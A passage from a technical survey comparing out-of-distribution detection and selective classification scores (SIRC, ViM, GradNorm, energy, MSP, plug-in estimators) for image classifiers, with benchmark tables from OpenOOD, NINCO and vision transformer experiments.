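| Caltech-45 | 91.13 / 42.72 | 92.01 / 37.20 | 92.15 / 38.62 | 47.76 / 94.83 | 81.11 / 59.23 | 90.54 / 54.70 | 92.11 / 36.76 |
| OpenImage-O | 91.95 / 43.55 | 92.59 / 40.10 | 90.92 / 46.28 | 59.65 / 86.85 | 81.09 / 57.80 | 91.87 / 43.84 | 93.25 / 36.36 |
| iNaturalist | 94.23 / 33.21 | 94.90 / 28.01 | 94.13 / 31.70 | 40.07 / 97.32 | 91.00 / 34.46 | 90.13 / 56.97 | 94.82 / 28.51 |
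| Textures | 92.88 / 36.61 | 93.77 / 30.79 | 95.37 / 22.50 | 82.84 / 46.63 | 93.00 / 26.57 | 98.46 / 7.62 | 96.68 / 15.70 |
| SpaceNet | 95.94 / 23.74 | 96.95 / 16.43 | 98.45 / 8.49 | 58.32 / 86.43 | 94.76 / 26.01 | 97.63 / 13.19 | 97.36 / 13.70 |
| Colonoscopy | 95.75 / 26.52 | 96.87 / 17.55 | 97.51 / 14.19 | 38.09 / 99.64 | 90.54 / 42.85 | 94.42 / 44.55 | 96.72 / 18.10 |
| Colorectal | 94.86 / 30.28 | 95.93 / 23.43 | 99.07 / 5.00 | 53.93 / 88.78 | 98.98 / 4.98 | 98.04 / 8.84 | 96.41 / 20.42 |
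| Noise | 89.33 / 56.83 | 90.47 / 51.63 | 94.93 / 29.05 | 91.31 / 20.92 | 97.59 / 13.05 | 99.82 / 0.31 | 99.02 / 4.89 |
| ImageNet-O | 83.29 / 59.78 | 83.89 / 57.02 | 82.52 / 61.86 | 68.04 / 78.98 | 70.78 / 73.88 | 88.85 / 46.15 | 85.33 / 50.81 |

Residual is below chance on four of the ten OOD sets, with its lowest AUROC, 38.09%, on Colonoscopy. The features of these images tend to lie closer to the principal subspace than those of correctly classified images. Residual can also do well with one network and poorly with another. On iNaturalist, its AUROC is 40.07% here, but Wang and colleagues measured 76.76% with a BiT network trained on all 1,000 classes.

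ViM is sensitive to these failures. It accepts only 0.31% of Noise images but 44.55% of Colonoscopy images, more than three times the 14.19% that energy accepts without the residual. SIRC combines the same residual with entropy, and its FPR95 on Colonoscopy is only 0.55 points higher than that of entropy alone.

GradNorm has a different weakness, its low AUROC on Near-ImageNet-200. It scores 62.90% there, compared with 78.90% for ViM and 85.59% for MSP, although it reaches 98.98% on Colorectal. The feature norm alone has an AUROC of 52.27% on Near-ImageNet-200, which is close to chance, so multiplying by it adds mostly noise to the ranking.

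SIRC never falls far below entropy at detecting OOD images, and it finds the classifier's mistakes about as well as entropy does. But it is not the best detector for every kind of OOD image. ViM does better on Textures, SpaceNet, Colorectal, Noise and ImageNet-O, and energy does better on the satellite images and both medical sets.

SIRC's average gain also depends heavily on one dataset, Noise. Across the ten OOD sets, average FPR95 is 41.30% with MSP, 36.06% with entropy and 28.42% with SIRC, so part of SIRC's lead over MSP comes from using entropy. Adding the residual to entropy lowers the average by 7.6 points, but Noise accounts for about 60% of that gain. Across the other nine sets, the average gain is 3.3 points.

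The better choice of S₂ differed between the other two architectures that Xia and Bouganis tested. On DenseNet-121, adding the residual to entropy lowered average FPR95 from 32.66% to 26.51%, while adding the feature norm lowered it only to 31.20%. On MobileNetV2, the feature norm lowered it from 34.62% to 30.89%, and the residual lowered it to 32.95%. The residual still helped slightly there, even though its average AUROC was only 40.43%, probably because it worked on a few of the sets and SIRC limited the harm on the others.

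These results cover mistakes and OOD images separately, whereas *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) evaluates SIRC on the two together. Xia and Bouganis also computed the selective risk for different proportions of OOD images and different penalties for accepting them. MSP had the lowest risk when mistakes accounted for nearly all of the penalty. As OOD images became more common or more heavily penalized, SIRC's risk fell below MSP's. ViM and energy did the same on the OOD sets least like ImageNet, such as Textures and Noise, but had a higher risk than MSP at every setting on more similar sets, such as Caltech-45 and iNaturalist.

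### When the feature score does not help

SIRC limits the harm from a misleading S₂ because the multiplier never falls below 1. An average ID image already has a multiplier of 1.05, so even a very high S₂ makes an OOD image's doubt only about 5% lower than it would be with that multiplier. In ViM, by contrast, every decrease in the residual lowers the virtual logit in proportion, even after the residual reaches ordinary values.

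The same property makes SIRC behave like S₁ when S₂ is uninformative, so it misses the OOD images that the softmax score misses. On Near-ImageNet-200, when the threshold is set to accept 95% of correct predictions, SIRC accepts 58.93% of OOD images and entropy alone accepts 58.47%. Xia and Bouganis found little or no improvement on this dataset with any S₂ they tried. They suggest that softmax scores are best suited to cases like a cricket and a grasshopper, which belong to different classes but appear in hardly different kinds of image.

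SIRC also depends on how well the softmax ranks correct predictions above mistakes, and the training method can damage that ranking. Label smoothing, a common technique, moves a small part of the target probability from the correct class to the others. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, found that it consistently made mistakes harder to reject across several large tasks and architectures. Label smoothing lowers the largest logit more when a prediction is likely to be correct than when it is likely to be wrong. SIRC's S₂ would not repair this damage because it isn't meant to find mistakes.

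On ImageNet-200, adding S₂ hardly affected the detection of mistakes, but it can do more harm when images of known classes look different from the training data. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, tested only how well SIRC finds mistakes on corrupted photographs, drawings and other unusual images of known ImageNet classes. SIRC did better with the residual than with the feature norm on all five main networks. But the residual version matched or beat MSP's AUROC in only 215 of 385 combinations of network and test set, and in the worst case it was 3.9 points lower. An unusual drawing of a dog can have a long residual even if the network classifies it correctly, so SIRC may reject a prediction that it should accept.

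### Using several feature scores

The journal version of the SIRC paper adds a third choice of S₂, a KNN score. The method scales every feature vector to the same length and uses the negative distance to the tenth nearest of 12,500 training images. On Colonoscopy, KNN's AUROC was 94.80%, compared with 38.09% for Residual. Combining entropy with KNN in SIRC lowered the FPR95 there from entropy's 17.55% to 14.85%. But on Noise, SIRC had an FPR95 of 17.47% with KNN, compared with 4.89% with the residual.

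Since nobody knows in advance which feature score will work, Xia and Bouganis extended SIRC to use several at once. SIRC+ gives each feature score its own multiplier, with a and b set as before, and multiplies them all together:

C = −(S₁ᵐᵃˣ − S₁) · Πₘ (1 + exp(−bₘ[Sₘ − aₘ]))

One unusually low feature score lowers the SIRC+ score, and several lower it further because their effects multiply. In the earlier example, the OOD image with a confidence of 0.999 had one feature score six standard deviations below the mean. If a second feature score is equally far below its mean, the combined multiplier is 21.1², or about 445, and the SIRC+ score is −0.445. The ordinary ID image, with two average feature scores, gets −0.055, so SIRC+ now ranks the two images correctly. A confidence of exactly 1 would still give a score of zero, however low the feature scores are.

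SIRC+, which combines entropy with all three feature scores, improved on entropy more consistently than SIRC did with any single feature score. It improved results on both iNaturalist and Colonoscopy, where the residual alone had failed. On some sets, such as OpenImage-O, it also beat SIRC with the best single feature score. However, its detection of mistakes worsened slightly more than SIRC's did, because each additional score adds some irrelevant variation to the ranking of ID images.

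### Plug-in estimators and the optimal rule

Xia and Bouganis chose SIRC's formula for its shape. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, instead worked out which rule would be optimal if the distributions of ID and OOD images were known. It rejects an image x when

A · (1 − maxᵧ P(y | x)) + B · P_out(x) / P_in(x) > t

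The first term is the probability that the best available prediction for an ID image is wrong. The second compares how likely the image is under the OOD and ID distributions. A, B and the threshold t depend on the costs and on how many images the user is willing to reject.

The optimal rule adds the two terms, so either one can justify rejection by itself. It rejects an image that is far more likely to be OOD than ID even if the prediction is certain. SIRC cannot do this because it multiplies its terms, so the product is zero whenever doubt about the prediction is zero. Narasimhan and colleagues conclude that SIRC is not optimal in general.

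They also show why MSP alone is not enough. Suppose there are three known classes and one unknown class. Image A has a 30% chance of belonging to each known class and a 10% chance of belonging to the unknown one. For image B, these chances are 10% and 70%. A classifier trained only on the known classes divides the probability among those three, so it ideally gives both images an MSP of 1/3, and no MSP threshold can accept A and reject B.

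A plug-in estimator replaces the unknown quantities in the optimal rule with estimates. The first version by Narasimhan and colleagues, which they call black-box, needs only ID data. It uses MSP (S₁) for the first term and an existing OOD score (S₂), such as the feature norm, as an estimate of P_in / P_out. With equal weights, the combined score is S₁ − 1/S₂, and a higher value favors accepting the image.

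In the SIRC example, this gives 0.95 − 1/10 = 0.85 for the ordinary ID image and 0.999 − 1/4 = 0.749 for the extremely confident OOD image, so unlike SIRC, it ranks the ID image higher. But if S₂ were measured in units ten times smaller, its values would be 100 and 40, the scores would be 0.94 and 0.974, and the OOD image would rank higher. There is no natural reason for a feature norm to be on the scale of a probability ratio, but SIRC adjusts to the scale of S₂ automatically.

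On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-56, the black-box version with the feature norm did better than both forms of SIRC on all five OOD sets in the main comparison. The results on ImageNet with a BiT network were more mixed. The table shows the area under the risk-coverage curve, which averages the risk as the detector accepts different shares of the images, so lower is better. An accepted OOD image counts three times as much towards the risk as an accepted mistake. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities.

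| OOD set | MSP | SIRC, norm | Black-box, norm | SIRC, residual | Black-box, residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.227 | 0.222 | 0.261 | 0.211 | 0.191 |
| LSUN | 0.234 | 0.229 | 0.257 | 0.198 | 0.170 |
| CelebA | 0.241 | 0.248 | 0.337 | 0.178 | 0.145 |
| Colorectal | 0.218 | 0.220 | 0.283 | 0.161 | 0.149 |
| iNaturalist | 0.195 | 0.196 | 0.219 | 0.175 | 0.162 |
| Textures | 0.220 | 0.226 | 0.270 | 0.219 | 0.252 |
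| OpenImage-O | 0.203 | 0.200 | 0.222 | 0.201 | 0.215 |
| ImageNet-O | 0.325 | 0.313 | 0.333 | 0.327 | 0.378 |

With the feature norm, the black-box version is worse than MSP on all eight sets. With the residual, it is the best method on five sets and worse than MSP on the other three. The sum gives the feature score more influence than SIRC does, so the residual helps the black-box version more wherever it helps SIRC, but hurts the black-box version where it has no effect on SIRC.

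Here the black-box version with the residual does worse than MSP on Textures, ImageNet-O and OpenImage-O. This is surprising because Residual did best on Textures and ImageNet-O in Wang and colleagues' tests of a BiT network. The two papers may have computed the residual differently, so these three results are weak evidence against the additive rule itself.

The second version, called loss-based, learns the ratio from labelled ID images and an unlabelled mixture of ID and OOD images, such as those a deployed system has collected. Its training loss combines ordinary classification with a second task, distinguishing the labelled ID images from the mixture. On CIFAR-100, it had the lowest risk on five of seven OOD sets when the mixture contained the same kind of OOD images as the test. When the OOD images in the mixture and the test differed, the black-box versions often did better, even though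 they used no OOD data.

### How much the shape of the rule matters

Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, derived a similar additive rule for a slightly different problem, in which the detector must accept a minimum share of ID images. They compared it with SIRC using an OOD score close to the ideal one. For this score, they trained a simple classifier on ResNet-50 features to distinguish ImageNet images from up to half of each OOD set, and tested it on the rest. Users would rarely have such OOD examples, but the experiment shows how the two rules perform when S₂ is very good.

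The measure in the table gives equal weight to the error rate on accepted ID images and the share of OOD images accepted, and it is averaged over different shares of ID images accepted. It is a percentage, and lower is better. For the tuned columns, Franc and colleagues chose the constants that gave the best results on the test images.

| OOD set | MSP | SIRC | Additive | SIRC, tuned | Additive, tuned |
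|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 17.47 | 13.24 | 6.10 | 6.59 | 5.88 |
| NINCO | 13.59 | 10.94 | 8.05 | 6.61 | 6.67 |
| iNaturalist | 9.35 | 6.39 | 4.35 | 4.78 | 4.04 |
| Textures | 12.15 | 10.49 | 4.48 | 7.45 | 4.23 |
| OpenImage-O | 11.05 | 8.59 | 7.37 | 6.21 | 5.82 |

With its standard constants, SIRC is well behind the additive rule on SSB-hard. Tuning the constants a and b removes most of that gap and puts SIRC marginally ahead on NINCO. On these two sets, the standard constants seem to cause more of SIRC's shortfall than the product form does. On Textures, a gap of more than three points remains after tuning. A user without OOD examples could not tune the constants this way.

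The additive rule loses this clear advantage when S₂ is an ordinary OOD score. With GradNorm as S₂, SIRC scored 16.99% on SSB-hard and 12.96% on NINCO, slightly better than the three leading additive combinations. On iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, two of those combinations beat SIRC and the third, which used ODIN, did worse. With its original choices of S₂, SIRC hardly improved on MSP for similar classes. On SSB-hard, it scored 17.49% with the residual and 17.21% with the feature norm, against 17.47% for MSP. The quality of S₂ therefore matters more here than the choice between a product and a sum.

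Franc and colleagues also prove that no method trained only on ID data can be guaranteed to come close to the optimal rule for every possible distribution of OOD images. Any such method therefore depends on an assumption about what OOD images look like. SIRC's assumption is that they have a lower S₂ than ID images. With the residual as S₂, the Colonoscopy and iNaturalist images violate it.

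## The OpenOOD tests: good on textures, weak on similar classes

Most of the results so far come from papers that chose their own networks, OOD sets and settings. Zhang and colleagues compared the test settings of more than 100 papers on OOD detection and a closely related task, and found no consistent pattern. Their benchmark, OpenOOD v1.5, tests about 40 methods, including GradNorm and ViM, under the same rules.

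### The rules of the benchmark

The benchmark has four training sets. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 three times on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 and averaged the results. For ImageNet-1K, they used a single ResNet-50 with publicly available weights and 76.18% accuracy on the ID test images.

Both ImageNet tests use SSB-hard and NINCO as near-OOD sets, and iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O as far-OOD sets. The CIFAR-10 test uses CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (small photographs of objects) as near-OOD sets, and MNIST digits, SVHN house numbers, Textures and Places365 scenes as far-OOD sets. The CIFAR-100 test uses the same sets, except that CIFAR-10 replaces CIFAR-100 as a near-OOD set.

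A detector can do well by picking up differences in image style or quality unrelated to the objects shown. To limit this, Zhang and colleagues included a set from the same source as the training images in every near-OOD group and left out two older test sets with obvious image artefacts. They also removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images from the CIFAR tests because these overlapped with known classes.

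Some earlier papers chose a detector's settings on the test images. OpenOOD chooses them by AUROC on separate validation images whose OOD classes do not appear in the test. For ImageNet-1K, these are 5,000 ID images and 1,763 OOD images held out from OpenImage-O. The OOD validation images come from the same collection as one of the far-OOD sets, and none come from a near-OOD set, so the tuning may favour settings that suit far-OOD images.

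### Near-OOD and far-OOD results

The table shows near-OOD AUROC followed by far-OOD AUROC, in per cent, averaged over the datasets in each group. An arrow marks results below MSP.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.03 / 90.73 | 80.27 / 77.76 | 83.34 / 90.13 | 76.02 / 85.23 |
| Energy | 87.58↓ / 91.21 | 80.91 / 79.77 | 82.50↓ / 90.86 | 75.89↓ / 89.47 |
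| GradNorm | 54.90↓ / 57.55↓ | 70.13↓ / 69.14↓ | 72.75↓ / 84.26↓ | 72.96↓ / 90.25 |
| ViM | 88.68 / 93.48 | 74.98↓ / 81.70 | 78.68↓ / 91.26 | 72.08↓ / 92.68 |

GradNorm beats MSP in only one of the eight comparisons, far-OOD detection on ImageNet-1K, where it leads by five points. ViM beats MSP on far-OOD images with all four training sets. On near-OOD images, it beats MSP only with CIFAR-10, and by less than a point. Energy never falls more than a point below MSP. On near-OOD images, ViM scores 3.8 points below energy on ImageNet-1K and 5.9 points below it on CIFAR-100, so adding the residual hurts detection there.

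*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detector that checks whether an image's features stay within the ranges seen in training. It also reprints the OpenOOD results in more detail, including the percentage of ID images each score wrongly rejects when it catches 95% of OOD images. On ImageNet-1K, ViM does better than MSP with far-OOD images, rejecting 24.67% of ID images compared with 51.45%. It does worse with near-OOD images, rejecting 71.35% compared with 65.68%, and both of these rates are too high for most practical uses.

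The next table shows the CIFAR results by test set, also in AUROC.

| Training set | OOD set | MSP | Energy | GradNorm | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.19 | 86.36↓ | 54.43↓ | 87.75 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 88.87 | 88.80↓ | 55.37↓ | 89.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | 92.63 | 94.32 | 63.72↓ | 94.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 91.46 | 91.79 | 53.91↓ | 94.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 89.89 | 89.47↓ | 52.07↓ | 95.15 |
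| CIFAR-10 | Places365 | 88.92 | 89.25 | 60.50↓ | 89.49 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 78.47 | 79.05 | 70.32↓ | 72.21↓ |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 82.07 | 82.76 | 69.95↓ | 77.76↓ |
| CIFAR-100 | MNIST | 76.08 | 79.18 | 65.35↓ | 81.89 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 78.42 | 82.03 | 76.95↓ | 83.14 |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 77.32 | 78.35 | 64.58↓ | 85.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | Places365 | 79.22 | 79.52 | 69.69↓ | 75.85↓ |

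GradNorm scores below MSP on all twelve pairs. With CIFAR-10, it is close to chance on SVHN and Textures, where Huang and colleagues, using a ResNet-20, had found it much better than energy. Its results also vary more between training runs of the same architecture, with a standard deviation of 7.37 points on MNIST and 6.36 on SVHN, compared with 1.57 and 0.40 for MSP.

With CIFAR-100, ViM's far-OOD average is almost four points higher than MSP's. Its largest lead is on Textures, but it scores more than three points below MSP on Places365.

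### ImageNet-1K by dataset

The ImageNet-1K averages also hide large differences between test sets. The table shows AUROC on the same ResNet-50. ViM's OpenImage-O result is calculated from its far-OOD average.

| Score | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O | NINCO | SSB-hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradNorm | 93.89 | 92.05 | 84.82 | 74.02 | 71.90 |
| ViM | 89.56 | 97.97 | 90.5 | 78.63 | 65.54 |

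Excluding Textures lowers ViM's far-OOD average from 92.68% to about 90.0% and GradNorm's from 90.25% to 89.4%, so ViM's lead shrinks from 2.4 points to less than one. GradNorm is more than four points better on iNaturalist, where ViM also did poorly with BiT because of short residuals. But on OpenImage-O, the most varied of the three sets, GradNorm's AUROC is slightly lower than MSP's far-OOD average of 85.23%.

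The near-OOD averages of the two scores differ by less than a point, but ViM is 4.6 points better on NINCO and GradNorm is 6.4 points better on SSB-hard.

*Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) has results for comparison with MSP on each set, but they are for a ResNet-50 with different pretrained weights and do not include GradNorm.

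| Score | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O | NINCO | SSB-hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.80 | 77.34 | 82.29 | 76.73 | 68.32 |
| Energy | 51.16↓ | 49.14↓ | 53.78↓ | 54.68↓ | 54.10↓ |
| Residual | 90.28 | 94.38 | 87.63 | 69.77↓ | 55.27↓ |
| ViM | 92.15 | 95.01 | 89.80 | 72.15↓ | 57.94↓ |

ViM beats MSP on all three far-OOD sets but does worse on both near-OOD sets. Energy is close to chance on every set with these weights, so ViM's good results depend mainly on the residual. On SSB-hard, the residual is not much better than chance either.

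These results also allow a rough estimate of MSP's separate scores on NINCO and SSB-hard from its near-OOD average in OpenOOD. MSP's AUROC here is 8.4 points higher on NINCO than on SSB-hard. If the gap is the same with the OpenOOD weights, MSP scores about 80% on NINCO and 72% on SSB-hard. GradNorm would then match MSP on SSB-hard but score about six points lower on NINCO. ViM would score about six points lower than MSP on SSB-hard and one or two points lower on NINCO.

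### Narrow test sets

ViM's developers themselves warned that a detector can overfit to a test set with a narrow range of OOD images and get good results without being better in general. Bitterwolf and colleagues cite their term for this problem, "hackability". Textures is narrow in this sense, with only 47 kinds of pattern, yet it counts for a third of the far-OOD average on ImageNet.

Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend reporting results for every OOD class as well as the average. An improvement on most classes is better evidence than a higher average, which could come from a few easy classes.

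They also tested detectors on 17 sets of simple synthetic images, such as the plain black images a broken or covered camera could produce. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. ViM failed several of these tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. On a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, trained only on ImageNet-1K, ViM accepted every black, white and grey image, while MSP accepted none. A good result on Textures therefore doesn't show that ViM will detect all images that clearly differ from the training data.

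### Full-spectrum detection

In the tests above, the ID images come from the same source as the training images. OpenOOD also has a full-spectrum setting, which adds unusual images of known classes that the detector should still accept. For ImageNet-1K, these are 10,000 images with corruptions such as blur, images in other styles such as drawings, and a newer collection of photographs of the same classes. The OOD sets stay the same. Classification accuracy on the combined ID images is only 54.35%.

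| Setting | MSP | GradNorm |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.02 / 85.23 | 72.96 / 90.25 |
| Full-spectrum | 60.79 / 72.32 | 62.70 / 83.49 |

Both GradNorm and MSP get worse, but GradNorm drops less. On near-OOD images it goes from three points below MSP to almost two points above, and its far-OOD lead grows from 5 to 11 points. This may be partly because GradNorm's output factor V, unlike MSP, hardly falls when the network splits its probability for an unusual image among a few similar classes.

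This advantage depends on how the network was trained. With PixMix, which alters the training images to make the classifier more robust, GradNorm's full-spectrum results are 61.07% on near-OOD and 70.00% on far-OOD images. MSP does better on both, with 62.51% and 73.47%.

The full-spectrum setting also counts every accepted image of a known class as a success, even if the network misclassifies it. The network's accuracy is 54.35%, so it misclassifies nearly half of the ID images, and a detector for SCOD should reject those.

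### Known objects in OOD test sets

Low results can also come from errors in the test sets, because an image labeled OOD may show an object from a known class. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore count an image as OOD only if it contains no object from any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, even in the background.

They found two kinds of error. In the first, an OOD class overlaps with a known class. For example, Places includes hayfields, although "hay" is an ImageNet class. In the second, the OOD class is new but an image in it also shows a known object, such as a plane in a photograph of the sky. Removing overlapping classes by name fixes only the first kind.

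To measure how common these errors are, they inspected 400 random images from each test set and ignored the unclear cases. The table shows the share of the remaining images that contained a known object.

| Test set | Images with a known object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| Textures without four overlapping classes | 20.0% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
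| iNaturalist | 2.5% |

More than half of the Places images in GradNorm's main test should therefore not count as OOD. iNaturalist and OpenImage-O have the fewest errors.

A known object in the background can make a better classifier look like a worse detector. One photograph shows an unfamiliar animal, a flying fox, with oranges behind it. A vision transformer recognises the oranges with high confidence, so MSP accepts the image and the test counts an error. A weaker ResNet-50 wrongly predicts a squirrel monkey, but with confidence low enough that MSP rejects the image, which the test counts as correct.

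Bitterwolf and colleagues measured the effect by removing the images with known objects and retesting a vision transformer. On Places, FPR95 fell by 19.6 points for MSP and 26.3 for the Mahalanobis score. Species is a set of plant, animal and fungus photographs, and 57.0% of its images showed known objects. On that set, FPR95 fell by 25.6 points for MSP and 33.2 for the Mahalanobis score. The errors had therefore made both detectors look worse than they were, especially the Mahalanobis score, which was the better of the two.

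### How the errors affect AUROC

Because AUROC is an average over pairs of ID and OOD images, the effect of these errors is easy to calculate. If c is the share of test images that show a known object, then

AUROC = (1 − c) · A_unknown + c · A_known

where A_unknown is the AUROC on the truly OOD images and A_known is the AUROC on the images with known objects. An ideal detector would have an A_unknown of 100%. If it treated the images with known objects like any other ID images, its A_known would be 50%. Its measured AUROC on SSB-hard would then be only 58.4% + 20.8% = 79.2%, so ViM's 65.54% and GradNorm's 71.90% are closer to the best possible result than they look.

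On Textures, the same ideal detector would get 90% if 20% of the images show known objects. ViM gets 97.97%. Even if its A_unknown were 100%, its A_known would have to be about 90%, so it must give most of the images of known objects low ID scores too. Many of these images may be close-ups, such as zebra stripes, that look very different from ordinary photos of the same class. Rejecting them is an error by Bitterwolf and colleagues' definition, but the test counts each rejection as a success.

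The same applies to GradNorm on Places. Its AUROC with BiT was 84.82%, while the ideal detector would get about 70%. GradNorm's A_known must be at least 74%, so part of its good result comes from rejecting scenes that contain known objects. The 70% and 74% figures are approximate because c was estimated from a sample of 400 images, which is accurate only to within a few percentage points.

### NINCO and changes in ranking

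Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO to avoid these problems. They chose 64 classes that do not overlap with ImageNet-1K under any reasonable reading of the class names. For example, they excluded Sumatran orangutans because ImageNet has an orangutan class, even though that class's scientific name refers only to the Bornean species. They then checked every image by hand, with a vision transformer's five most likely classes displayed as a reminder, and removed any that visibly contained an object from an ImageNet-1K class or were doubtful.

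Some rankings changed on the new set, NINCO. On one vision transformer, ViM had the lowest average FPR95 on the older sets, but the Mahalanobis score had the lowest on NINCO. A variant of that score, relative Mahalanobis, rose from sixth to second. Among networks scored with MSP, vision transformers pretrained on images and text were best on the older sets, but a ConvNeXt did better on NINCO.

These changes are partly due to NINCO's different classes, not just the cleaning. The Places and Species results above test the cleaning more fairly because they compare the same test set before and after removing images.

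### The most confident errors

Krumpl and colleagues looked at individual errors instead of averages. Their detector, PRISM, combines features from several layers of a network. It multiplies the distance to the nearest class mean within a principal subspace by the squared length of the residual outside that subspace. They examined the OOD images that PRISM scored as most likely to be ID, and the known class each one most resembled.

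On SSB-hard, many of these images were almost indistinguishable from known classes. PRISM matched cruise liners with the class "ocean liner" and hot-air balloons with "balloon". An image labelled "black olives" showed a pizza with olives on it, and PRISM matched it with "pizza". Such mistakes are due more to the labels than to the detector. On Textures, PRISM matched striped patterns with zebras and freckled ones with bananas.

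NINCO had fewer obvious errors of this kind, although Krumpl and colleagues still found a snorkel in the background of a photograph of a giant clam. In other images, the unfamiliar object took up only a small part of the frame. For example, PRISM confused a child drinking a glass of milk with someone eating an ice lolly. Many of the remaining errors involved classes that differ only in small details.

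The examples are a selection, with no count of how often each kind of error occurred. They also come from PRISM, so GradNorm and ViM may make different errors. Known objects cannot explain all the errors on similar classes. In the medical and industrial sets that Krumpl and colleagues also examined, the most confident errors showed hardly any obvious overlap with known classes. Those errors came from blur and other image defects, or from objects with a similar shape, texture or colour.

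### Weak results that survive cleaning

GradNorm's low AUROC on NINCO is a failure of the score, since Bitterwolf and colleagues checked every image. The evidence against ViM on NINCO is weaker. They tested ViM on another ResNet-50, where its AUROC averaged 81.3% across the 64 classes, compared with 81.5% for MSP. But at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, ViM accepted 78.6% of OOD images and MSP accepted 72.4%. On this network, ViM is at best as good as MSP at detecting similar classes.

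ViM's result on SSB-hard is harder to judge. Known objects lower its absolute AUROC, but they also affect MSP. For known objects to explain the whole estimated six-point gap between ViM and MSP, ViM's AUROC on the images containing them would have to be about 15 points lower than MSP's, which would mean ViM is much better at recognising those images as familiar. That is possible, but nothing in the tests above suggests it.

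The errors make little difference on iNaturalist and OpenImage-O. If the images with known objects scored like other ID images, removing them would raise ViM's AUROC on iNaturalist from 89.56% to about 90.6%, and GradNorm's on OpenImage-O from 84.82% to about 86.6%. The errors do not explain GradNorm's failure on CIFAR-10, because it also fails on digits and house numbers, which do not resemble any of the ten classes.

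ViM also does well on Textures after accounting for the images that contain known objects. Even if it had rejected all of those images, its AUROC on the truly OOD textures would still be at least 97%.

Classes that differ only in small details remain difficult on clean images, even for better detectors. The Mahalanobis score with a vision transformer had the lowest average FPR95 of the combinations tested on NINCO, but it accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, often confusing them with sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which it confused with bagels. The fur seal photographs contain enough information to tell the two animals apart, because a network trained on the larger ImageNet-21K, which has a fur seal class, classified 92% of them correctly. ImageNet-1K has no fur seal class, so the features of a network trained only on it need not separate fur seals from sea lions.

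## The same scores on vision transformers and other networks

GradNorm and ViM were less than three AUROC points apart on far-OOD images with OpenOOD's ResNet-50, but 51 points apart with a vision transformer. A ResNet is a convolutional network, which builds its features by sliding small filters across the image. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, represents each patch as a vector and mixes information between the patches in every layer. ViT-B/16 is a medium-sized vision transformer with patches of 16 × 16 pixels. Swin-T is smaller and mixes information mainly between neighbouring patches.

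The table gives the ImageNet-1K results that Yahiaoui and colleagues list for both networks. Each entry is AUROC followed by FPR95, which here means the share of ID images flagged as OOD at the threshold that flags 95% of OOD images.

| Score | ViT-B/16, near | ViT-B/16, far | Swin-T, near | Swin-T, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 73.52 / 81.85 | 86.04 / 51.69 | 76.75 / 71.06 | 86.30 / 49.16 |
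| Energy | 62.41 / 93.19 | 78.98 / 85.35 | 73.23 / 83.31 | 81.32 / 75.59 |
| GradNorm | 39.28 / 94.71 | 41.75 / 92.65 | 47.58 / 93.82 | 35.47 / 96.61 |
| ViM | 77.03 / 73.73 | 92.84 / 29.18 | 75.24 / 74.86 | 93.20 / 24.77 |

With ViT-B/16, GradNorm scores below chance on all five test sets, from 35.60% on NINCO to 44.99% on Textures. With Swin-T, it reaches chance level only on SSB-hard, at 50.36%. Reversing the score's sign would raise its far-OOD result on ViT-B/16 to 58.25%, which is still far below MSP. The same change would lower its result on the ResNet-50 from 90.25% to 9.75%.

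### What could reverse GradNorm

GradNorm is the product of the feature norm U and the output factor V, so at least one of them must be misleading on these networks. The softmax probabilities are informative, since MSP stays well above chance on ViT-B/16 and GEN, which also uses only the probabilities, reaches 91.35% on far-OOD images. If V is informative too, OOD images must have larger feature norms often enough to outweigh it.

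That makes U the more likely cause but doesn't prove it, because V can differ a lot between predictions with the same MSP. V/C is about 1 if a network gives one class 50% and spreads the rest evenly over the other 999, but about 2 if it splits its probability equally between two classes. A network that often makes the first kind of prediction on ID images could have a misleading V and a useful MSP. Separate AUROCs for U and V on this network would show whether U is the cause.

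One possible reason for a misleading feature norm is layer normalisation, a step that ViT-B/16 applies just before its classifier. It subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry and divides by their standard deviation. The result z has the same Euclidean length for every image, √768 or about 27.7 with 768 features. The network then multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned bias:

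hₖ = γₖ zₖ + βₖ

If this step made U the same for every image, GradNorm would rank images by V alone. Losing the information in the feature norm could then explain a below-chance result only if V alone scored below chance.

However, U is the L1 norm, which can vary even when the Euclidean length is fixed. For example, the normalised vectors (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) and (1, 1, −1, −1) both have a Euclidean length of 2, but their L1 norms are 3.46 and 4. At the same Euclidean length, a vector with one dominant entry has a smaller L1 norm than one with evenly sized entries. If ID images activate a few features strongly and OOD images activate many features weakly, U will be larger for the OOD images. This would reverse the ordering that GradNorm relies on, but it is an inference from the formulas, not an experimental finding.

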